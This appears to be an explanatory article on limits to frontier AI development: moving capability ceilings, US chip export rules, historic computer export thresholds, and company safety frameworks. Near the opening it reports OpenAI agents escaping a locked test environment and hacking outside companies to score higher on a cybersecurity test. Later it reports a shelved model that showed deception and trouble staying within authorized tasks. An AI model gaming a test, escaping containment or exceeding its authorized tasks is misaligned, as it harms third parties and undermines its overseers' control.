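# Rising Limits on AI Capability: Ceilings That Move by Schedule or on Safety Evidence

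## Level caps, rate limits and ceilings that move

AI developers make their systems more capable by training them with more computing power and by finding better methods. Systems at or near the highest capability reached so far are called frontier models, and governments, companies and researchers have proposed rules to limit how far or how fast these may advance. Some proposals would hold AI at a fixed level, while others would let it advance at a restricted pace. A third kind, between these two, sets a limit for the present and states in advance how it will rise, either on set dates or once developers have shown specified evidence that the next step is safe. Versions of this idea appear in US export rules for AI chips, in AI companies' safety policies, in draft treaties, and in proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI put forward in 2026.

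On July 21 of that year, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman later said that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatories at an early count, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The think tank IFP later put the number above 1,300.

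The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capability could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask for a pause. It is less clear what pace they would accept. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one signer, Dean Ball, who has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Such a limit would not restrict development until progress sped up further.

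In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided evidence of such a speed-up. A small team from METR, an evaluation organization, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance was tentatively estimated to account for some 80% of the acceleration. The size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR was more confident that the change was not explained by faster growth in training compute, the total computing used to train a model. This matters for the design of limits because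 a cap on training compute only indirectly affects progress that comes from AI doing research.

### Four rules in simple notation

A developer's level at time t is x(t). This may be the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the developer's largest training run, or a score on a capability test.

- A level cap: x(t) ≤ C. The developer may not go above C, whatever its level was before.
- A rate limit: x(t+1) ≤ g · x(t). In each period the developer may multiply its own previous level by at most g.
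- A scheduled ceiling: x(t) ≤ C(t), where the rule-maker publishes the whole path C(t) in advance.
- An evidence-contingent ceiling: x(t) ≤ Cₖ, where the ceiling rises from Cₖ to Cₖ₊₁ only if the developer passes test k. Each such test is a gate.

The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" proposed a temporary level cap by asking for a six-month pause on training any model more capable than GPT-4, then the frontier. OpenAI has suggested two kinds of rate limit. It wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit the growth of computing for new models, and it raised the same idea for the growth of capability in *Governance of superintelligence*.

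Scheduled and evidence-contingent ceilings are both moving ceilings, which are level caps that rise under a rule known beforehand. Much discussion of "pacing" concerns moving ceilings. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to mean influencing when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. Setting a date for each level creates a scheduled ceiling, because it also determines the highest level allowed at any given time.

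### Why a scheduled ceiling is not a rate limit

Suppose the ceiling is 10^26 FLOP this year and triples every year, and a developer's largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP. The ceiling allows this developer to increase its training compute tenfold at once. A rate limit of three times a year would keep the developer below 10^26 FLOP until the third year.

| Year | Highest level under the scheduled ceiling (FLOP) | Highest level for this developer under a threefold rate limit (FLOP) |
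|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^25 (its present level) |
| 1 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 9.0 × 10^26 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2.7 × 10^26 |

For a developer already at the ceiling, the two rules allow the same growth as long as it uses its full allowance every year. If it trains nothing larger for two years, the ceiling then allows a ninefold jump, while the rate limit still allows only a tripling. A scheduled ceiling therefore limits how fast the frontier advances, and only when some developer is at the ceiling. If every developer were at 10^25 in year 0, they could all scale up tenfold without breaking the rule.

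How much the jump matters depends on whether other developers have already reached that level. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues for bounded growth because nobody knows where dangerous capabilities begin, so tests need the chance to catch them as they emerge. A developer that jumps to a level no one has tested could pass that point. A laggard that jumps to a level where rivals have worked for a year runs less of this risk, but it adds one more company at the frontier. felipecalerof notes that company-level caps bind only the leaders and let followers catch up, which makes some kinds of risk worse.

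A rate limit could instead apply to the field as a whole. If M(t) is the highest level anyone has reached by time t, the rule becomes x(t+1) ≤ g · M(t). Anyone behind the leader may then catch up at once, much as they may under a scheduled ceiling. But if the leader makes no progress for a year, this limit doesn't rise, whereas a published schedule keeps rising. The field-wide limit also avoids a problem with the individual one, which taken literally would shut out every newcomer, because any multiple of zero is zero.

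*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) describes its favored policy as a cap on the rate at which a technology may grow, but formally defines it as a series of caps on the technology's level, one for each date. A firm faces no penalty at or below the current cap and an infinite penalty above it. A firm that has fallen behind may reach the cap in one period, so the policy is a moving ceiling rather than a rate limit.

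In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator learns about a technology's dangers by seeing it scaled up and by letting time pass, and holds the cap steady or raises it based on what it has learned. The firm may know more than the regulator, and may gain more from success or suffer less from harm than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst-case guarantee across what the firm might know and want. If the technology has a finite number of levels, theirs is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) gives the corresponding result for level caps, where the policy with the best worst-case guarantee is a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota. These results favor caps that respond to time and evidence, but with a large reservation, since an infinite penalty assumes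 that the regulator can always see the level and enforce the limit.

### Counting inputs and measuring capability

A rule can cap what goes into an AI system or what the finished system can do. The inputs that proposals mention most often are the FLOP used in a training run, the number of chips, and the share of a company's computing that goes to research. felipecalerof writes that caps may be easier to monitor and enforce than taxes or regulation because chips and machine-hours are physical quantities.

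A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10^26 of them. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 such chips, plus the buildings and electricity to run them. Carlsmith (2026) adds in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the computing behind frontier AI comes from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments another point of control. An inspector can also compare the planned size of a run with the limit before the run starts.

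Computing used for research and development is harder to count than some other inputs. felipecalerof estimates, mainly from figures for one company in one year, that final training runs use only about a tenth of it. The rest goes to many experiments, synthetic training data and other purposes. An auditor could subtract the computing that serves customers from the company's total, but a dishonest company could report research computing as serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three measures that the company proposes to make public, including the allocation of computing, so at least one developer has this figure.

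Every input cap weakens as better algorithms get more capability from the same FLOP. Capping capability directly would avoid this, if someone could measure it well enough. Lifland and colleagues suggest a combined benchmark score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some tests kept private so that companies cannot train for them. Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Two models with equal loss may therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

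Rate limits are especially hard to apply to measured capability. A level cap needs only a test that shows whether a model is above or below the line. A limit on growth also needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. It is doubtful that any benchmark score provides one, since a model that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as capable. One supporter of a slower pace, whom thezvi quotes, admits to having no idea how to measure the speed limit.

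### What a moving ceiling might combine

Moving ceilings are meant to combine the simple check of a level cap with the gradual progress of a rate limit. An inspector would measure a developer's level once and compare it with a published figure. A rate limit also requires the developer's earlier level, which leads to disputes about old records and about whose history counts after a merger. It also rewards a company for training the largest model it can before the rule takes effect, since a higher starting point raises every later allowance. A scheduled ceiling gives no extra allowance to a company that has already trained a larger model.

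A moving ceiling may also last longer than a fixed one. Chips and algorithms keep improving while a limit holds, and this unused potential, or overhang, could cause a sudden leap in capability if the limit ended. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an estimate that the computing used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or quadrupled every year. If that trend continued and the frontier started at the ceiling, after three years developers would otherwise have used 64 times as much computing as a fixed cap allowed, but only about 2.4 times as much as a ceiling that tripled every year. A larger overhang may make a limit harder to enforce, as felipecalerof expects it to bring the ceiling within reach of more actors and increase the reward for breaking it.

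An evidence-contingent ceiling offers less certainty about pace than a scheduled one, because it contains no dates. It becomes a permanent level cap if nobody passes the next gate, and it does not slow a developer who passes three gates in a month. Gan describes the choice between fixing dates and fixing acceptable risk with an economic model in which a regulator does not know how productive safety research will be. If the regulator fixes the dates of progress, the risk varies with that productivity, whereas fixing the acceptable risk makes the delay vary instead.

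It may be impossible to keep both promises. In Gan's main scenario, safety research must halve the danger of the final model about 5.8 times to meet the limit on risk, and each halving takes 2.9 months even with all computing devoted to safety. The total is at least 17 months, and 30 are allowed. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule could meet both the limit and the deadline. The assumed productivity comes from forecasters' judgments because nobody has measured it, so the scenario shows how the conflict can arise but is weak evidence of how likely it is.

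### Four questions for every case

A rule may cap an input or a measured capability, and the cap may apply to one training run, to a company's whole research effort or to a country's stock of chips. A company can evade a cap on its total computing by splitting in two, but this does not help it evade a cap on single runs.

A cap may rise on a set date, after a test result, or at an official's discretion. Written rules often mix these triggers, and a scheduled increase that someone must confirm is really a discretionary one.

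If a ceiling rises on safety evidence, someone has to judge that evidence. Carlsmith envisages companies within one country submitting a safety case to a neutral body that builds no AI. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. He considers this much harder between rival states, because judging the case may require the developer's secrets and each side would expect the reviewers to leak them. A fully automatic schedule needs no reviewer once it is in force, but it cannot respond to bad news unless somebody has the power to override it.

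Gan lists what a regulator must observe to detect a breach under different rules, and the requirements vary widely. To enforce a lag on the models used for research, the regulator must know which model the researchers are using. To enforce a ceiling on risk, it must know the hazard itself, and for that it can rely only on the judgment of outside assessors. Those assessors depend on access. Anthropic cooperated with METR's assessment of the company but still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

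## US export controls: computing limits raised by date and by review

Two sets of US export controls have included computing limits designed to rise. They restricted the chips and computers that foreign buyers could get from American suppliers, but American companies could still build as much as they liked at home. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set a three-year timetable for raising its limits, but officials never enforced the rule. The controls on high-performance computers in the 1990s and early 2000s had no timetable. Presidents raised those limits after reviews, and Congress's auditors checked the presidents' reasons.

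### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with different terms for three groups of countries. Companies from 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could generally buy without a license if they certified they met certain conditions. Exports to China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau faced a presumption of denial. Buyers from all other countries could buy up to a limit.

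The bureau measured these limits in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A data center's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip when the rule appeared, has a TPP of about 15,800.

An ordinary country in the third group had its allocation capped at a fixed level of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. The US government could raise the cap by up to 100% if the country's government gave assurances that it would protect the chips. Once a country had used its allocation, the bureau's policy was to deny further applications.

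To become a "national validated end user", a data-center operator had to accept security requirements and pass a review by several US agencies, which also covered its business ties to embargoed countries. Each validated operator had its own computing cap in each country where it held an authorization, and this cap rose every calendar quarter.

| Period | Cap per company and country (TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
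|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
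| 2027, all quarters | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The figures are a scheduled ceiling on total installed chips, not a limit on how many could be added each quarter. An operator that bought nothing in 2025 could have installed all 120,000 H100s at the start of 2026. Even the first ceiling of 40,000 H100s was large. At the chip speed assumed in the previous section, that many would perform 10^26 operations in about 72 days.

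The same rule also set something close to a rate limit, letting a small buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Because this was a fixed amount, it did not shut out newcomers. Companies from the United States and its 18 partner countries could seek a single authorization to build data centers around the world. Under it, they could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside these countries and no more than 7% in any one outside country, and American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. These ceilings were percentages, so they rose automatically as a company grew.

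The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the quarterly figures to keep each validated operator about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the cluster needed to train the most advanced systems. The cap for early 2026 therefore implies that the bureau thought training such a system required about 120,000 H100s in early 2025. The lag would have stayed at 12 months only if the bureau had correctly forecast how fast the largest clusters would grow. If they had doubled every year from that starting point, the cap at the start of 2027 would have been only 7 months behind them, and if they had quadrupled every year, it would have been more than 15 months behind.

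One stated benefit of this staging was time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and to develop safeguards, before the largest clusters spread around the world. To qualify, an operator or a government had to show that it could protect chips and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and resale, but not that the AI systems trained on the chips were safe. Once an operator had qualified, its cap rose on the listed dates, even if no one had understood the risks or developed safeguards by then.

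The rule gave no figures for the years after 2027. The Commerce Department would have set them in annual reviews with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, so the limits would have depended on officials' judgment rather than a fixed schedule. The bureau planned to count chips by adding up the purchase orders that exporters had to attach to license applications, and to publish the totals. This count would miss chips that smugglers divert after the sale. The bureau also cited credible reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries where exports needed no license.

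### A model threshold that followed open models

The rule also controlled the export of weights for "closed" models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security regarded training compute as a reasonable proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available. It also tried to stop developers from hiding computing in earlier steps. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data and, unless the generating model's weights were public, those spent training that model.

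This threshold would rise when somebody published the weights of a sufficiently capable model, not on set dates. The control applied only above 10^26 operations or N, whichever was larger. N was the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open one, using the most efficient published methods and judging capability by a combination of widely used benchmarks. If a developer released an open model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models trained with less than that would no longer be controlled. If researchers later published a method that halved the requirement, the threshold would stay at 3 × 10^26, because the rule did not let N fall as algorithms improved.

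An exporter could classify its own model by relying on the bureau's guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. It could also ask the bureau to decide.

The bureau reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model that was weaker than one available for free. This is sensible as export control, but it meant that any developer, including a Chinese one, could have raised the American threshold by publishing a stronger model, whether or not that model was safe. An open release that spread a dangerous capability would have loosened the control on closed models with the same capability. The bureau did not control open weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for now, but it said the government would keep monitoring them.

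### Withdrawal and the present rule

Exporters were to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025. That month, four months into what the bureau had promised industry would be a three-year roadmap, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes protests from industry and from US partners and allies over the rule's impact. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of favored partners, so at least some of the opposition was probably about which countries had a ceiling at all, not how fast it rose. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of whether a timetable of this kind can work, but it shows how easily a new administration can drop one that rests on an agency's rule.

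The bureau told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised to formally repeal and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The repeal took another 18 months, and in that time companies could not be sure which parts of the old text still applied. The current rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. It restores the earlier license requirements for chip exports to embargoed countries and some others, and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion.

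It also requires a license for chips when the seller knows that a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing (about 760 H100s) to companies based in embargoed countries or Macau. Data centers that share work over a network count together. The cap is fixed, with no schedule for changing it, so it will equal fewer chips as chips get faster, unless officials raise it. The decision-makers also changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council.

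### The thresholds for high-performance computers

Under the older regime, officials measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The George H. W. Bush administration defined a supercomputer as any computer above 195 MTOPS, a level that many personal computers exceeded before the end of the 1990s. In February 1994 the Clinton administration raised that threshold to 1,500 MTOPS and the control level for most destinations to 500 MTOPS.

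A new policy in January 1996 removed the license requirement for most exports of computers up to 2,000 MTOPS and sorted countries into four tiers by level of US security concern. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers in these countries could get more powerful computers without a license than military buyers could. President Clinton announced further increases to the limits in 1999 and February 2000, and later changes were larger.

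| Date of change | Level above which exports to tier 3 countries needed a license (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, lower for military buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for both |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The civilian level rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months on average. The pace was uneven, with the last two changes raising the limit almost sevenfold in 17 months.

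From 1998 onward, the National Defense Authorization Act for that fiscal year required the president to report to Congress before a new level took full effect. The report had to address how widely other countries could already supply computers at that level, identify the computers' military uses, and assess how those uses would affect US national security. On paper, this was close to a gate, because every increase required a security assessment.

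The license level could rise at once, as it did in August 2000. Exporters also had to notify the government before shipping computers above a certain level to tier 3 countries, but this notification level could rise only a set time after Congress received the president's report. President Clinton sent his report on August 30, 2000, and the notification level rose from 12,500 to 28,000 MTOPS 180 days later, on February 26, 2001 (Federal Register, 2000).

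By then he had already sent Congress the next report. *High Performance Computer Export*, a notice for exporters, dates it to January 19, 2001. The wait was by then only 60 days, so the notification level rose again on March 20, to 85,000 MTOPS. The 28,000 level had applied for 22 days, too short a time for anyone to learn much from it.

From the same day, according to the notice, exporters no longer had to file reports after shipping computers below the new level without a license. Each increase therefore removed some information that a later review could have used.

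### What the auditors found

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress and is now called the Government Accountability Office, examined the reasons for these increases several times. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reviewed the 1996 decision, which relied on a Stanford University study. The study had concluded that high-performance computers were uncontrollable because they were available worldwide and governments lacked the resources to control them. GAO found that the study lacked evidence for this conclusion and had not assessed how countries of concern could use the computers for military purposes.

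GAO also tested the claim about availability, and reported in testimony from the same period that American manufacturers knew of no sales they had lost to foreign competitors in tier 3 countries. Russia, China and India had built their own high-performance computers, but experts believed their capabilities were limited. GAO's analysis suggested that tier 3 countries could not get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restriction. So, at least for these buyers, computers above the old limit were not yet freely available from foreign suppliers when the government raised it.

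GAO repeatedly found the reports that Congress required after 1998 inadequate. GAO (1999) found that the president's report of July 1999 did not fully address what the law asked for. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) judged the January 2001 changes inadequately justified because the president's report did not cover all the significant military uses at the new level or assess their effect on national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reached a similar conclusion about the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the new justification again fell short of the law's requirements.

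GAO criticized the reasoning behind the increases but did not show that the higher levels had harmed US security. Showing harm would have required the kind of study that GAO accused the government of leaving out. But its findings reveal a weakness in the procedure. The waiting period began when Congress received the report and ended on a known date, so unless Congress passed a new law, a poor security assessment had the same result as a good one. An approval requirement would have kept the ceiling where it was until someone accepted the evidence.

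### A ceiling that follows the market

The official reasons for the increases mostly concerned the supply of computers. The Federal Register notice justified 28,000 MTOPS by the "widespread commercial availability" of such computers, which made it a "realistic and enforceable control level". *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter in a Commerce Department report, ties the adjustments to continuing improvements in computer technology. Officials based the increase to 190,000 on a forecast. According to IT World Canada, they told Congress that high-performance computers would flood the market in early 2002, mainly systems using 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO objected that officials had relied too heavily on evidence from industry associations.

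Judging by this record, officials raised the ceiling because they believed that computers on the market already exceeded it or soon would. Better evidence about security played little part. Their belief about the market was doubtful in 1996, and in 2002 it rested partly on products that were not yet available in large numbers.

There is still a good argument for following the market. A control on goods that anyone can buy elsewhere protects nothing, while it costs exporters sales and occupies licensing officers with harmless shipments. If the 195 MTOPS level had stayed in force, companies would have needed a license to export many ordinary personal computers. In 1998, GAO recorded a version of this argument, which held that controls below 7,000 MTOPS would become less and less effective and that keeping them would damage the credibility of export controls in general.

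A country that could not buy one large machine could also get around the limit without breaking it, by connecting many small ones, each below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts clusters of easily available workstations or personal computers as high-performance computers. The AI rules of 2025 and 2026 address clustering by adding up the chips in a data center, or across an operator's data centers in a country.

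The argument from availability depends on a factual claim about which buyers can get which machines, and in what quantity. GAO checked that claim for tier 3 in 1998 and found little support for it. Exports can also contribute to foreign availability. China, for example, had assembled some of its high-performance computers from American processors. And the argument shows only that an old limit has stopped working, not that the next level is safe. If a dangerous capability becomes available everywhere, an export agency may be right to stop controlling it even though the danger has grown.

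Limits on development would not necessarily become obsolete in the same way. A government that capped only its own developers would face similar pressure to raise the cap as soon as foreign developers passed it, and its companies could make the same argument. Treaty limits on training compute would be designed to avoid this by covering every country able to train a frontier model. If they succeeded, no outside supplier could make them obsolete, although better algorithms still could.

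## Company safety frameworks: building further only once safeguards are shown

The companies that build frontier models have published limits on their own development, beginning with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The original idea was that a company could build more capable models only if it had safeguards strong enough for them, which made these frameworks evidence-contingent ceilings. Most other ceilings of this kind are still proposals, while companies have worked under these for about three years. However, the frameworks are voluntary, and each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are strong enough.

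### How evaluation-gated scaling works

Anthropic (2026) announces the third version of its policy and describes the method as a set of if-then commitments. The company names a capability that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping people with little training make biological weapons, and sets a threshold for how much help would be too much. It tests its models as they become more capable. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have a stated set of safeguards in place before it goes further. Some safeguards prevent misuse, for example by blocking dangerous requests, and others protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2.

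Each threshold acts as a ceiling, and safeguards raise it. Capability tests only show whether a model has reached it. A developer may keep scaling without new safeguards as long as the tests find no dangerous ability, so the ceiling has no effect if the tests miss one.

Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin because a company cannot test a model continuously. Anthropic was to test again whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after three months of other improvements. The tests were also meant to detect warning signs before the threshold, with a buffer of six times the effective compute. If a model with effective compute E shows no warning signs, and the buffer is right, a dangerous model would need more than 6E. The company would test again at 4E, when effective compute could still grow by at least half before reaching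 the threshold.

This reasoning only works if someone can predict how capabilities grow with effective compute, and Anthropic concluded that it could not do this confidently. It removed the sixfold figure in version 2.0, in October 2024, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Instead, the company had to argue affirmatively that a model was far enough from each threshold. This put the burden of proof on the developer but replaced a fixed number with a judgment.

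### The promise to pause and the first use of ASL-3

In its 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Version 2.0 kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

After the policy's first year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported several lapses on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026). Its most recent evaluations were three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It dealt with two of them by changing the rules, extending the three-month interval to six months and dropping the buffer. It justified the longer interval by arguing,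 reasonably, that frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve the tests, but it did not need any outside body to accept that argument.

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that its models had passed the threshold for biological weapons. The safeguards were ready, so the company did not have to stop development. Anthropic says the policy made it develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because it could not sell new models without the filters.

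On May 14 of that year, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Version 2.2 no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model's weights. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through people bypassing the filters than through theft. The reasoning may be correct, but the company relaxed part of the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it.

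The episode also showed how hard it is to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Once Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly, it could not argue convincingly that the risk was low. But those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. A company that waited for a clear answer would have to hold back its models for the length of each trial. Applying the safeguards early avoids this wait, as long as the company knows how to build them.

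### How the commitment to stop ended

Anthropic doubted that it could do this for the levels above ASL-3. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call this the policy's most significant update yet. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it would no longer pause even if development went beyond its safety measures, citing heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation.

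Anthropic said in its announcement that ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, and that policymakers had shifted their attention to competitiveness and economic growth. It added that the higher levels might also require security that no company could achieve alone. A RAND report described protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels to make compliance easy, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

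Anthropic also argues in the new policy that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause before a failed safety check had forced it to stop training, so nobody knows whether it would have kept its word. Such a promise is easy to keep until a company reaches a capability level for which it has no safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew the promise when it saw that level approaching.

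Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances that depend on its competitors. These promises cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross a threshold for automated AI research.

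| Anthropic's situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
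| A competitor is close, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No promise to delay, but Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks |

Anthropic's ceiling can therefore rise for a reason unrelated to safety, because the promise no longer binds the company once a rival catches up. The US government reasoned similarly when it raised its computer export limits, arguing that foreign buyers could get the machines elsewhere. Anthropic's lead may also be too short for the promise to matter much. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

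Anthropic's chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission, must also approve it. Employees can report violations anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe. Anthropic can pause whenever it sees fit, and it added a sentence saying so in April 2026 after readers asked.

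### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind do when safeguards are not ready

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes "high" capabilities from more dangerous "critical" ones. OpenAI may continue developing a model with a high capability but may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A critical capability requires safeguards during development too, and OpenAI still commits to halting further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. It may relax its requirements if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but only if it announces the change and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

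Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, an internal governance body must accept a safety case before the general release of a model that reaches one of the company's critical capability levels. For dangerous levels of AI research ability, the same applies before large-scale internal use. These conditions restrict how the company may use a model it has already trained, so missing safeguards would delay that model's use but not necessarily the training of the next one.

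OpenAI's most prominent decision to hold back a model also concerned a release. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks.

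The gate worked in this case, since OpenAI withheld a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own test results. It had less effect on the pace of development. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) estimated that the autumn's safety problems had delayed the company by about six weeks. A gate at release protects customers and the public from a bad model, but researchers can still use what they learned from building it.

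### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is meant to detect the beginning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors over several generations. It has been the hardest threshold to define. Anthropic added a version of it in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. By February 2026, the company found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the lower one, which concerned the work of entry-level researchers. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that such assessments were more subjective than it would like.

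Under version 3.4, Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, and automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it had sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

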